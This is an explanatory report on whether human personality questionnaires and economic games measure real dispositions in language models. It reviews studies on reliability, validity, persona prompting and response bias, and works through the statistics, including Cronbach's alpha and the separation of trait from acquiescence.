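# Do human personality tests and economic games measure anything real in language models?

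## The tests, the games and what validity requires

A large language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict how a given text continues. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. For several years, researchers have been giving the models tests that psychologists and economists use on people: personality questionnaires, measures of concern for others, and simple games about dividing money. The models usually answer, and their answers add up to scores that look just like a person's. Researchers disagree about whether these scores measure any property of the model.

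A model might choose "agree strongly" when a statement describes it as kind to others, or give away 50 points when it has 100 to share with a stranger. Either answer may reflect a general tendency to treat people considerately. But the model may also agree with almost any statement, its training may have rewarded answers that sound nice, or it may have learned from the questionnaire and discussions of it. It may split the points equally just because half is the obvious number. One answer can't distinguish between these explanations. To draw conclusions about the model, a researcher has to justify each step from the answer to a score, from the score to a lasting disposition, and from the disposition to what the model does when nobody is testing it.

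### The instruments

Big Five inventories are the most common personality questionnaires in this research. They describe personality along five dimensions: openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Psychologists derived these dimensions from the words people use to describe one another. Respondents rate how well short statements fit them, usually on a five-point scale, and the researcher combines the ratings into a score for each trait. Psychologists use the scores to infer how a person typically thinks, feels and behaves compared with other people. Someone with a high agreeableness score, for instance, should be more considerate and cooperative than most.

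Social value orientation is the weight a person gives to someone else's payoff relative to their own. To measure it, psychologists ask people to choose repeatedly between ways of dividing money with an anonymous person, then convert the choices into an angle that is higher when they give more weight to the other person's payoff. They use the angle to distinguish competitive or self-interested people from prosocial ones, and to predict who will cooperate when doing so lowers their own payoff. The measure records choices instead of the self-descriptions that an inventory collects, but this difference is smaller with a language model, because the payoffs are normally just numbers in a prompt and the model has no use for them.

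In the dictator game, one player divides a sum of money and the other has to accept the division. Economists treat the amount given away as a sign of generosity or of respect for a norm of fairness, since the giver gains nothing by it. In the ultimatum game, the second player can reject the offer, in which case neither gets anything. Offers in this game reflect both generosity and calculation, because a low offer may be rejected. Rejections show that a person will give up money to turn down an unfair division.

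### Consistent scores and meaningful scores

A construct is the property a test is meant to measure. Reliability is how consistent the test's results are. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027), a review of research on language models in psychology, distinguishes three forms. Test-retest reliability is agreement between scores from the same respondent on separate occasions. Parallel-forms reliability is agreement between versions of the test that differ in wording or format but not in meaning. Internal consistency is agreement among items meant to measure the same construct. The Big Five Inventory-2, a 60-item questionnaire by the psychologists Christopher Soto and Oliver John, has good test-retest reliability. When the same people took it eight weeks apart, their scores correlated at 0.76 to 0.84.

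A test's reliability limits how strongly its scores can correlate with anything else, because random error weakens correlations. The correlation cannot exceed the square root of the reliability, so a test with a reliability of 0.40 cannot correlate above about 0.63 with any outcome, however strong the underlying link.

High reliability does not guarantee that a score is meaningful. In Lin's example, a clinical thermometer in boiling water gives the same maximum reading every time. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the intended construct. It belongs to an interpretation of particular respondents' scores, not to the questionnaire itself. The evidence can be of several kinds, illustrated here with a self-report conscientiousness scale.

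| Evidence | What researchers check | Conscientiousness in people |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Whether the items cover the construct | The statements range over order, diligence and dependability, not just tidiness |
| Response process | Whether answers come about in the way the interpretation assumes | Respondents think back over their own habits before they choose an option |
| Internal structure | Whether the items group as theory predicts | Conscientiousness items correlate more with each other than with neuroticism items |
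| Convergent | Whether the score agrees with other measures of the same or a related construct | Friends who rate the person give similar scores |
| Discriminant | Whether the score stays apart from measures of different constructs | The score correlates only weakly with sociability |
| Predictive | Whether the score forecasts behaviour outside the test | Higher scorers tend to get better grades |

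In 2004, Denny Borsboom and colleagues proposed a stricter standard, under which a test is valid for an attribute only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. The first condition is easy to forget when testing people, because they plainly do worry and make plans. Lin points out that a model might endorse "I worry about the future" every time, but that anxiety in people presupposes experience of time, a persistent self and a body that threats can harm. Correlations among questionnaire answers cannot show that a model has these.

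### Why a new population needs new evidence

Test developers choose their items and fit their scoring to the answers of a particular population. Nobody would use the SAT, an American university admissions test for older adolescents, to assess young children. Even among adults, a statement can mean one thing in one culture and something else in another. Psychologists therefore check for measurement invariance: respondents with the same level of the trait should have the same chance of giving each answer, whichever group they belong to. In the usual linear model, the answer $X_i$ to item $i$ is

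$$X_i = \alpha_i + \lambda_i\,\xi + \varepsilon_i$$

where $\xi$ is the respondent's level of the trait, $\alpha_i$ a baseline for the item and $\varepsilon_i$ noise. The loading $\lambda_i$ expresses how strongly the trait moves the answer. If baselines or loadings differ between people and language models, equal scores no longer imply equal levels of the trait.

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, examine one openness item, "inventive, finds clever ways to do things". In a sample of 470 people, the item's loading on openness was 0.60, so openness explained about 36% of the variation in answers. They then gave the whole 60-item inventory to OpenAI's GPT-4 a hundred times. The loading was 0.25, so openness explained only about 6% of the variation. They also had to drop 18 items from the analysis because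 GPT-4's answers to them never varied.

The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the human loading comes from differences between 470 people and the GPT-4 loading from differences between a hundred runs of a single model. If one person with a fixed level of openness took the test a hundred times without remembering it, the variation in their answers would be mostly noise, and the loading would be low too. Sühr and colleagues acknowledge that treating one model as a population is disputable, but add that experiments which created variation artificially, for example by telling the model to answer as different personas, did not find invariance either. Researchers therefore can't assume that the human loadings hold for models. To establish the loadings for models, they would need a sample of many models, and it is not obvious what that sample should contain.

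### What exactly is answering?

Part of the difficulty lies in how developers build and run these systems. They first train the network to predict text. According to *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), this teaches the network to continue text in the manner of many characters, real and fictional. Instruction tuning then adjusts the network on dialogues between a user and an assistant, so that it answers questions and follows requests instead of just continuing the text. Whoever deploys the model can also begin every conversation with a system prompt, a text that sets out a role and rules. The temperature setting controls how much chance enters the choice of each word. At zero the model always picks the most likely word, and at higher settings it sometimes picks less likely ones. A new conversation normally starts with no trace of earlier ones, but within a conversation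 everything so far influences what follows.

The way a test is given can create or remove consistency in a model's answers. At temperature zero, a model answers a repeated questionnaire almost identically each time, but Lin warns that this setting may be the least like ordinary use. Sühr and colleagues left GPT-4's earlier answers in the conversation as it went through the inventory, so it could match later answers to them. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, gave each item on its own. Coherent answers across a questionnaire are better evidence of a disposition when the model can't see its earlier answers.

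The respondent could be at least four things. The first is the set of weights, the learned numbers that make up the network and stay fixed until the developer changes them. The second is the deployed system, meaning the weights together with a system prompt and settings. Hagendorff, Dasgupta and colleagues (2023), in *Machine Psychology*, recommend treating self-report scores as a property of a model with a particular system prompt, not of the model in general. The third is a persona, which Marks and colleagues would choose. On their account, users mostly deal with "the Assistant", a character that the network simulates, and traits are better attributed to the character than to the network. The fourth is the single conversation. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that we talk to a virtual entity bound to one conversation's thread of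 memory.

The choice of what counts as the respondent affects the statistics as well as the philosophy. Different scores in two conversations are as unremarkable as different scores from two people if each conversation is a separate individual, but they count as unreliability if the weights are the respondent. The choice also determines whether a prompt telling the model to be a shy librarian replaces the respondent or puts it in a new situation. Jung and colleagues treat each model as one individual, as most studies do without saying so. The deployed system, over many separate conversations, seems the most workable choice, because it is what users interact with and researchers can sample it repeatedly and find out that they were wrong about it. It also leaves the metaphysics open. Loi (2026), in *This Is So Claude!*, argues that people might reliably recognise a way of responding as typical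 of Claude without knowing which entity, if any, persists from one response to the next.

Researchers also use these instruments to test whether models can stand in for human participants. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) lists this among the reasons it matters whether models have measurable dispositions, along with everyday usability and the assessment of risky or harmful choices. But a simulation succeeds if its answers match those of the people it simulates. A model that could imitate any personality on request would do this very well, while revealing little about how it behaves by default. This report is about models' own dispositions, and covers simulations only where they bear on those.

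### The dispute over traits

Sühr and colleagues argue that treating a model's scores on human tests as measures of human traits is an ontological error, a mistake about what kind of thing is there to measure. A heart-rate monitor strapped to a robot arm may return a number even though the arm has no pulse. The tests were calibrated on people, so their scoring may not work for models. The constructs also summarise regularities in the lives of embodied, social beings, and models may have nothing corresponding to them. Sühr and colleagues also object that the usual studies are too easy to pass. Average Big Five scores in one human reference sample run from 2.89 to 3.66 on a five-point scale, and many mindless answering habits also produce averages near the middle. Human-looking averages are therefore weak evidence that a model has a personality.

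In *LLMs Aren't Human*, Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion. They review the literature on six features that psychologists commonly use to define personality traits, and find that models fully meet none of them. The evidence that models have coherent internal patterns is mixed, and the few studies of whether these last over time conflict. Models' scores are not consistent across situations, since they change with the prompt and the assigned role. The scores also do little to distinguish one model from another, because most models show much the same flattering profile. The reviewed studies support an influence of traits on behaviour in some tasks but not in others. The sixth feature is that traits usefully summarise a person, and test items such as "I am the life of the party" hardly apply to software.

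"Not fully met" covers several different problems. For stability over time and influence on behaviour, the review mostly reports thin or conflicting evidence, which calls for more studies but is not yet a negative result. The point about individual differences is weaker than it sounds, since models could all score high on agreeableness and still differ reliably from one another. A model that changes its answers when told to play a character is following an instruction, as an actor does. The stronger objection is that scores also change when the wording changes in ways that should not matter.

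Other researchers require much less than a human trait. *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) uses "personality" only for patterns of questionnaire responses and disclaims any enduring characteristics behind them. That is a safe definition, but it leaves aside whether the questionnaires measure anything beyond the responses. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (Zhao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) defines a trait more demandingly, as a tendency that recurs across tasks and distinguishes one agent from another, where an agent is a model that works through a task in many steps. The study used no questionnaire and looked for such tendencies in records of 80 models at work. It started with 318 features of action and language and kept those that were stable within a task (a reliability of at least 0.7), ranked models somewhat alike across tasks (an average correlation of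 at least 0.3), and had at least 10% of their variance between models after the effects of the task and the surrounding software were removed. The last threshold is lenient, because up to 90% of the remaining variation can come from differences between runs of the same model. Still, a feature could fail any of the three checks, and only 79 passed them all.

Keeling and Street (2026) go further in *What's it like to be a chat?*, arguing that the characters in chatbot conversations exist as "real patterns" with minds of their own, because attributing beliefs and desires to them is the efficient way to predict how a conversation will go. Personality scores don't require so strong a conclusion. A disposition can be real in the way that a guitarist's style is, to borrow Loi's comparison. Listeners recognise the style in a solo they have never heard, without the style having to exist as a separate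 entity.

The two camps disagree less than the word "ontological" suggests. Sühr and colleagues would accept evidence of measurement invariance, together with links to the established indicators of the human trait, and they want researchers to build new tests around the dimensions on which models actually vary. Zierahn and colleagues allow that models may have stable characteristics of their own. Those who look only for dispositions would accept a tendency that recurs, differs between models and predicts behaviour, whatever it is called. Neither side sees much value in a score that doesn't predict anything, and Jung and colleagues say that a test that produces such scores is of very limited value for evaluating models.

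This report therefore uses "real" in the more modest sense. A score measures something real if it reflects a tendency of the deployed system that persists across rewordings, occasions and separate conversations, cannot be explained by habits of answering, and shows up in what the system does outside the test. The system need not have feelings or any knowledge of itself. Calling the tendency "agreeableness" also requires evidence that the items work for models as they do for people. A model could have a measurable disposition that has no name in any human inventory.

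## How a personality inventory is given to a model, and the case that it works

### From item to score

To give a personality inventory to a model, a researcher writes a prompt containing an instruction, a statement from the inventory and the possible answers. In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023), Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues used prompts such as "Evaluating the statement, 'I value cooperation over competition'", followed by a request to rate how accurately the statement describes the model, from 1 ("very inaccurate") to 5 ("very accurate").

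A printed questionnaire has a fixed layout, but in a prompt the researcher has to choose whether the options are numbers, letters or phrases, which comes first, and whether there is a neutral one in the middle. In *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025), each item appears twice, with the options in opposite orders, and only an exact copy of one of the listed phrases counts as an answer. Using both orders is a sensible precaution, because *R.U.Psycho?* (2025) reports that when researchers inverted and relabelled the options of a 21-item depression inventory, the scores of GPT-4o mini and a Llama model fell far enough to change the severity category.

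The researcher must next choose how much of the questionnaire the model sees at once. *QSTN* (Kreutner, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2025) describes asking each item in a new conversation, asking the items one after another in the same conversation, or putting the whole questionnaire in a single prompt. The single prompt is fastest. With 16 survey questions and Meta's Llama-3.3-70B, simulating the full sample took about an hour and a half that way, almost three and a half hours with separate conversations, and nine and a half hours with one long conversation. But items that share a conversation can influence one another, and their order may matter. In *CAPE* (2025), Gemini-1.5-Flash and Llama-3.1-8B produced clearly different Big Five profiles when the items were grouped by trait, while two GPT models barely changed. Separate conversations avoid both problems, although people don't take questionnaires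 that way.

The researcher must then get an answer out of the model. A model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. One method takes whichever of "1" to "5" is most probable as the first token of the reply. Another restricts the output to the listed options, and a third lets the model write freely and then sorts its reply into one of them. In *Survey Response Generation*, Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025) compared eight such methods by having models answer surveys of political attitudes in the role of people described to them. They varied the order and labelling of the options and measured agreement between the versions, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For models with 32 to 70 billion weights, agreement was 0.27 with first-token probabilities, 0.74 with restricted output and 0.76 when the model wrote freely first. The gap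 suggests that some apparent instability comes from how researchers read the answers, although these surveys were not personality tests.

Some replies contain no answer because the model refuses, hedges, or objects that an AI has no habits to report. Restricting the output hides this, because the model must choose an option even if it would have declined. With free text, the researcher can search for an option and then for typical refusal phrases, as in *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?* (2024), and then decide whether to drop the item, ask again or record a neutral answer. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026) makes a good case for counting refusals as evidence about the instrument. When eight models were asked to put an exchange rate on two outcomes, 8.6% of replies were refusals and 71.9% were valid, compared with 92.3% valid for a qualitative version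 of the question.

Screening can also remove evidence. *Is Self-knowledge and Action Consistent or Not* (2024) excluded any set of answers that used the same number throughout. That is reasonable with people, who may be careless or bored. But five of the 56 models in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* gave the same answer to all 300 items, and the same rule would have removed this useful information about them.

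Scoring is simpler. Agreement with a forward-keyed item indicates more of the trait, and agreement with a reverse-keyed item indicates less. On a five-point scale, the researcher therefore replaces an answer $x$ to a reverse-keyed item with $6 - x$, then averages all the items for the trait. Suppose a model answers four neuroticism items like this:

| Item | Keying | Answer | Scored as |
|---|---|---|---|
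| I worry about things | Forward | 2 | 2 |
| I get stressed out easily | Forward | 3 | 3 |
| I keep my cool | Reverse | 4 | 6 − 4 = 2 |
| I am relaxed most of the time | Reverse | 4 | 6 − 4 = 2 |

The score is (2 + 3 + 2 + 2) / 4 = 2.25, on the calm side of the midpoint of 3. If the researcher forgot to reverse the last two items, it would be 3.25, on the anxious side. If the model refused to answer "I keep my cool", the score would be 2.33 if the researcher dropped the item and 2.5 if they filled in a neutral answer. A model that answered 4 to everything would score 3.

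### Turning one model into 1,250 respondents

*AI Psychometrics* (Pellert, Lechner and colleagues, 2024) proposed using inventories as diagnostic tools for models, on the view that models acquire traits, "metaphorically speaking", from the many people who wrote their training text. But a single score can't show that an inventory works on a model, because the usual statistics for reliability and validity describe how scores vary together, and one respondent answering once provides no variation.

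In *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2025), Serapio-García and colleagues had each of 18 models answer as many different people. Each prompt told the model to respond in a way that matched a short biography, such as that of someone who works in an animal shelter and likes mushroom ravioli. The researchers combined 50 biographies with five ways of introducing each test statement and five wordings of the rating scale, which made 1,250 simulated respondents.

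Each respondent took two Big Five inventories, the 300-item IPIP-NEO and the older 44-item version of the Big Five Inventory. They also answered questionnaires about mood, aggression, values and creativity. Every item had its own prompt, so no answer could influence another. Because the same 1,250 combinations recurred in every questionnaire, the researchers could compare a simulated person's extraversion scores on the two inventories.

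They measured internal consistency with Cronbach's alpha and two related statistics, and required at least 0.70 on all three. Alpha is

$$\alpha = \frac{k}{k-1}\left(1 - \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sigma_i^2}{\sigma_X^2}\right)$$

where $k$ is the number of items, $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance of the answers to item $i$ across respondents, and $\sigma_X^2$ is the variance of their total scores. If the items vary independently, the variance of the total equals the sum of the item variances, and alpha is zero. If people who score high on one item also score high on the others, the total varies more and alpha approaches one.

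For convergent validity, they checked whether the two inventories agreed about the same trait. For discriminant validity, that correlation had to exceed the correlations between different traits by at least 0.40 on average. These are some of the results:

| Model | Alpha across the five traits | Average correlation, same trait | Average correlation, different traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.95 to 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.42 |
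| Flan-PaLM 540B | 0.95 to 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.39 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.88 to 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.55 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 0.29 to 0.53 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Llama 2 70B, without instruction tuning | −0.63 to 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.03 |

GPT-4o and Flan-PaLM 540B, an instruction-tuned Google model, passed all of these checks. GPT-3.5 Turbo was reliable but did not separate the traits well enough. Base models, which have had no instruction tuning, failed regardless of size. Alpha rises with the number of items, so the high alphas are weaker evidence than they seem. With 60 items per trait, an average correlation of 0.15 between items gives an alpha of 0.91. The agreement between the inventories is stronger evidence, because they differ in length and come from different research traditions.

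The scores also correlated with scores on other questionnaires much as they do in people. Simulated people with high agreeableness reported less aggression, and those with high extraversion reported more positive moods. In Flan-PaLM 540B, conscientiousness correlated at 0.74 with valuing achievement.

The biographies explain some of this coherence. Most are about jobs, pets and food, but a few describe traits that the inventories measure. One character is "usually very shy", another has depression and anxiety, and a third is organised enough that people notice. A model that interprets these sentences correctly should give matching answers on both inventories.

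### Turning traits up and down

In a second experiment, Serapio-García and colleagues put the traits into the prompt. They compiled 104 adjectives, such as "silent" and "talkative" for extraversion, and added qualifiers from "extremely" to "a bit" to define nine levels of each of the five traits. Combined with the 50 biographies, this gave 2,250 prompts. Scores followed the instructions closely. GPT-4o's median extraversion was 1.02 at the lowest level and 4.90 at the highest, almost the entire range of the scale. Control was weaker when the prompt set all five traits at once, with the average gap between GPT-4o's low and high scores shrinking from about 3.5 points to 2.5.

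Agreement between questionnaires might come from the questionnaire format alone, so the researchers had four models write social media updates in character, using the same 2,250 descriptions. They then rated the personality in the text with software developed on people's status updates. Inventory scores correlated with these ratings at 0.67 on average, compared with 0.38 in earlier research on people. This is their best evidence that the scores predict something outside the questionnaire.

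However, the same description produced both the score and the text. Telling a model that it is extremely talkative makes it agree that it is talkative, and also makes it write like a talkative person. For GPT-4o, the level in the prompt correlated at about 0.97 with the inventory score and 0.82 with the personality in the text, averaged over the traits. If nothing connected the score to the text except the prompt, we would still expect a correlation, among prompts targeting a given trait, of roughly

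$$r_{\text{score, text}} \approx r_{\text{prompt, score}} \times r_{\text{prompt, text}} = 0.97 \times 0.82 \approx 0.80$$

The reported 0.67 is an average over four models and also includes prompts that targeted other traits, so the figures aren't directly comparable. But a correlation of that size doesn't require any disposition beyond following the description. The comparison with people also favors the models, because most people are near the middle on each trait, while the prompts included many extreme characters, and a wider spread tends to raise correlations.

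### Validity on a shopping questionnaire

Another paper called *AI Psychometrics* (Li, Lin and colleagues, March 2026) reported convergent, discriminant and predictive validity for GPT and LLaMA models. It tested a construct from the Technology Acceptance Model rather than personality. That theory holds that people adopt a technology when they find it useful and easy to use. Thirteen items covered how useful Amazon's product recommendations are, how easy they are to understand, and whether the respondent intends to keep buying from Amazon.

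Li and colleagues found that changing the temperature or random seed barely varied the answers, so they began each run by picking a question at random and assigning it a random answer. The model then answered the other questions in random order, with all earlier answers in its context. They did this 500 times for each of four models and gave the same questionnaire to 248 people. GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and LLaMA-3 passed the tests of convergent validity, while LLaMA-2 failed, with an alpha of only 0.41 for purchase intention. All four models passed the test of discriminant validity.

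Each run starts from a random answer, so the differences between runs can't come from differences in the model's own attitude. If the assigned answer is that recommendations make shopping very enjoyable, a consistent model will go on to rate them as useful. Such consistency shows that the model has learned which answers belong together. Li and colleagues describe their subject as psychological reasoning, the ability to understand and predict what people think and do, and their evidence supports that description better than it supports a claim about the models' attitudes.

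The predictive result also means less than the term suggests, because it only relates answers within one questionnaire, and the models never bought anything. Answers about usefulness and ease of use accounted for 44% of the variation in stated purchase intentions for GPT-4o, 18% for GPT-3.5 and 60% for people. Usefulness had the stronger link with purchase intention in all four models, but ease of use had by far the stronger link in people (0.65 against 0.22). Li and colleagues still count this as agreement with human data, because all the links are positive and statistically significant.

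### Portraying a trait and having one

If a novelist filled in two personality inventories for each of 1,250 characters, her shy characters would score as introverted on both. Her answers to items about the same trait would be consistent (a high alpha), and the diary entries she wrote for the characters would match their scores. We could conclude that she understands introversion very well, but we still wouldn't know whether she is introverted herself.

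The statistics used by Serapio-García and colleagues have the same limitation. Correlations and alphas depend on how respondents differ from the average. If a model were a little more agreeable in every role, all 1,250 agreeableness scores would rise by about the same amount, and the correlations would stay the same. These statistics therefore can't detect a disposition that the model has in every role, although it would affect the average scores. On average, instruction-tuned Llama 2 and Mixtral models scored higher on socially desirable traits than their base versions, and lower on neuroticism. But this could reflect training to give flattering answers as easily as how the models generally behave.

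The base models' failure also suggests portrayal, because they had not been trained to follow requests and were being asked to answer as someone else. Serapio-García and colleagues noticed that validity improved as reading comprehension and reasoning did, and suggested that the mechanisms behind those abilities also help models emulate personality.

The evidence supports a narrower but still useful conclusion. Some instruction-tuned models can answer the items coherently in character, and a researcher can use an inventory to check whether a persona prompt has changed a model's self-description. *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?* (2026) uses a questionnaire this way in simulated social networks, with the caution that an induced trait may not last through a long interaction. In *Stable Personas* (2026), models' self-reports hardly changed between the sixth and eighteenth turns of a conversation,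 but observers saw the strongest personas fade. In *‘Personality test’ shows AI chatbots mimic human traits*, a statement published by St John's College, Cambridge, Serapio-García warned that a chatbot can call itself very agreeable and still behave aggressively in real tasks with the same prompts.

There is a reasonable reply to the novelist comparison. If Marks and colleagues are right, a chatbot's usual assistant is a character that the network portrays, so an inventory that works for 1,250 other characters might also work for the assistant. For a model, having a trait could simply mean portraying it consistently by default. I find no flaw in that last claim, but the claim that the inventory would work for the assistant needs evidence.

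The assistant has no short biography to base its answers on, and developers train it directly in how to talk about itself. Its self-description could therefore differ from its conduct in a way that an invented character's does not.

To test this, researchers would have to give many models two inventories without assigning them traits in the prompt, check whether both inventories rank the models in the same order, and then see whether the models that score as more agreeable also treat people more considerately. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* compares models and attributes most of the differences in their scores to answering habits.

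## Answers driven by the response scale instead of the question

If someone agrees both that they worry about things and that they are relaxed most of the time, we learn that they tend to agree, but little about how anxious they are. This tendency is called acquiescence, or yea-saying, and is the best-known form of response bias in people. Response bias is a tendency to choose one end of a scale, or one labelled option, regardless of the item's content. If models have similar biases, two models could get different neuroticism scores without differing in anything that resembles neuroticism.

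Jelena Meyer, David Garcia and Dirk Wulff tested this in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*. They gave 56 instruction-tuned models the 300-item IPIP-NEO personality inventory and a battery of questionnaires and choice tasks about risk. They compared the results with existing data from 20,993 people who took the inventory and 1,507 who took the risk battery. They treated each model as one respondent and didn't prompt it to play a character. In the main version of the experiment, they presented each item in a separate conversation at temperature zero and told the model to give only one of the listed answers.

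### Separating the trait from the bias

Meyer and colleagues assume that an answer combines the trait, the bias and noise. The answer of respondent $i$ to item $j$ is

$$x_{ij} = m + k_j(\theta_i - m) + b_i + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here $m$ is the midpoint of the scale (3 on a scale from 1 to 5), and $\theta_i$ is respondent $i$'s level of the trait on the same scale. The response bias $b_i$ is positive if the respondent leans towards the high end and negative if they lean towards the low end. The noise $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is whatever else affects respondent $i$'s answer to item $j$. The keying $k_j$ is +1 for a forward-keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed item.

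The method depends on reverse-keyed items, which reverse the trait's effect on the answer but not the effect of the bias. A respondent whose neuroticism is one point above the midpoint will answer "I worry about things" one point higher and "I keep my cool" one point lower. A bias of +1 raises both answers by one point.

Averaging over many items removes most of the noise. A respondent's mean raw answers to the forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items, before anyone reverses the scoring, are then roughly

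$$\bar{R}_f = \theta + b \qquad\qquad \bar{R}_r = 2m - \theta + b$$

Subtracting the second from the first eliminates the bias, and adding them eliminates the trait. This gives an estimate of each:

$$\hat{\theta} = m + \tfrac{1}{2}(\bar{R}_f - \bar{R}_r) \qquad\qquad \hat{b} = \tfrac{1}{2}(\bar{R}_f + \bar{R}_r) - m$$

Suppose a model's raw answers on neuroticism average 4.0 for the forward-keyed items and 3.6 for the reverse-keyed ones. Its trait estimate is 3 + (4.0 − 3.6)/2 = 3.2, and its bias is (4.0 + 3.6)/2 − 3 = 0.8. It is barely on the anxious side of the midpoint, but it leans heavily towards agreeing. Using only the forward-keyed items would give a score of 4.0 and make the model seem anxious, while using only the reverse-keyed items would give 6 − 3.6 = 2.4 and make it seem calm. A questionnaire with equal numbers of both gives 3.2, because the bias cancels out.

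These estimates describe a single model. To find out why models differ from one another, Meyer and colleagues looked at how the two means vary together across respondents. Let $\sigma_\theta^2$ be the variance of the trait and $\sigma_b^2$ the variance of the bias, and assume that the two are unrelated. Bias moves both means in the same direction and the trait moves them in opposite directions, so their covariance is $\sigma_b^2 - \sigma_\theta^2$. With the noise averaged out, each mean has a variance of $\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_\theta^2$. The correlation between them is therefore

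$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_b^2 - \sigma_\theta^2}{\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_\theta^2}$$

and the share of the variance that comes from bias is

$$\pi_b = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_\theta^2 + \sigma_b^2} = \frac{1+\rho}{2}$$

The correlation is −1 and the bias share is 0% if respondents differ only in the trait, while the values are +1 and 100% if they differ only in bias. Any remaining noise pulls the correlation towards zero, which would make people and models look more alike than they are, but this effect is small with at least 24 items of each kind for every trait.

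### What separates one model from another

People whose mean agreement with forward-keyed items was higher had lower mean agreement with reverse-keyed ones. In models, the two means rose and fell together on all five traits.

| Correlation between forward and reverse means | All 56 models | The 51 models whose answers varied | 20,993 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | +0.73 | +0.63 | −0.73 |
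| Conscientiousness | +0.64 | +0.57 | −0.74 |
| Extraversion | +0.81 | +0.74 | −0.75 |
| Agreeableness | +0.61 | +0.55 | −0.69 |
| Neuroticism | +0.68 | +0.59 | −0.82 |

Leaving noise aside, bias therefore accounts for 81–90% of the differences between models and 9–16% of the differences between people. The middle column excludes the five models that gave the same answer to all 300 items, the most extreme cases of response bias. Without them, the formula still gives a share of about 78–87%. The sample of 56 respondents is small, and the 95% interval for agreeableness runs from +0.42 to +0.75, but even the lower end is far from the human figure.

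Reverse-keyed items often contain a "not", and models sometimes miss negations. A model that missed one would agree with two opposite statements and seem biased when it had only misread the item. Meyer and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis without the negated reverse-keyed items. The correlations changed by −0.03 to +0.08, so misread negations can't explain the result.

Some models were biased towards the high end of the scale and others towards the low end. Meyer and colleagues doubt that training models to please their users caused this, because it would more plausibly make all of them agree too much, but they don't offer a firm explanation of their own. A habit of giving self-flattering answers wouldn't count as bias in their equation. It would raise agreement with statements about being kind and lower agreement with statements about being rude, just as agreeableness would, so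 it would end up in the trait estimate.

Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, also found that the form of a question affected models' answers, in a way that did not resemble the human tendency to agree. Five models answered 3,394 English questions about legal texts, such as whether a sentence is a definition. When Braun reworded a choice between two labels as a yes/no question, the models chose the second label, now expressed as "no", 31% to 203% more often. Braun concludes that the models favour the word "no", even after "Do you disagree that...?", where "no" expresses agreement.

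The counts fit that conclusion poorly. GPT-4o chose the first label 2,129 times in the neutral version, so if it were consistent, it would have answered "no" to the "disagree" version 2,129 times. It did so 1,476 times, and the other four models also fell short. The models may tend to reject the statement they are given, or they may have misread "disagree". The German and Polish questions showed no clear pattern. Braun's data are good evidence that the wording changes the answers, but not that models prefer a particular word.

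### How bias alone can look like reliability

When items have equal variances, Cronbach's alpha depends only on the number of items $k$ and the average correlation between them, $\bar{r}$:

$$\alpha = \frac{k\bar{r}}{1 + (k-1)\bar{r}}$$

On instruments with few or no reverse-keyed items, the average correlation between items across models was 0.61. Ten such items have an alpha of (10 × 0.61) / (1 + 9 × 0.61) = 0.94, which most researchers would consider excellent. But bias alone can produce this figure. If some models lean towards the high end of the scale on all ten items and others towards the low end, the items will correlate strongly, whatever they are about.

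Reverse-keyed items reveal the problem because reversing an item's score also reverses the direction of its bias. The following figures come from applying the response model to imaginary respondents who differ only in bias and noise. They answer a ten-item questionnaire whose raw answers correlate at 0.61.

| Reverse-keyed items out of ten | Average correlation after scoring | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
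| 0 | 0.61 | 0.94 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 0.18 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 0.30 |
| 5 | −0.07 | −1.74 |

With one reverse-keyed item, alpha is still well above the usual threshold of 0.70, even though the questionnaire measures nothing. With five, alpha is negative because half the scored items now correlate negatively with the other half.

The real instruments followed this pattern closely. Meyer and colleagues use "response orthogonality" for the proportion of an instrument's items on which trait and bias favor opposite answers. Across 29 instruments, counting each Big Five trait as one, the share of reverse-keyed items correlated with the average correlation between items at −0.95 in models and −0.41 in people. The models' alphas were 0.85 to 0.96 on the forward-keyed instruments and around zero or below on the balanced ones. People's answers were less consistent than the models' on forward-keyed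 instruments but much more consistent on balanced ones, as we would expect if people's answers mostly reflect traits.

Changes to the procedure made little difference. Meyer and colleagues showed the models earlier items, took answers from token probabilities instead of generated text, and reversed the order of the options. Across ten such conditions, the correlation stayed between −0.83 and −0.95, and it was about the same for models below and above the median size of 7.5 billion weights.

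High alphas can be misleading in people too. Arias, Ponce and colleagues (2020), in *A valid and reliable measure of nothing*, followed up experiments in which nonsense statements had produced very consistent answers. They gave 610 people eight statements about intelligence, with the word "intelligence" replaced by "gavagai". About 81% gave the word some meaning, so to many of them the statements were not nonsense. Models may also respond to a coherent meaning that an item's designers never intended, and a high alpha doesn't show whether the answers reflect that meaning or the intended trait.

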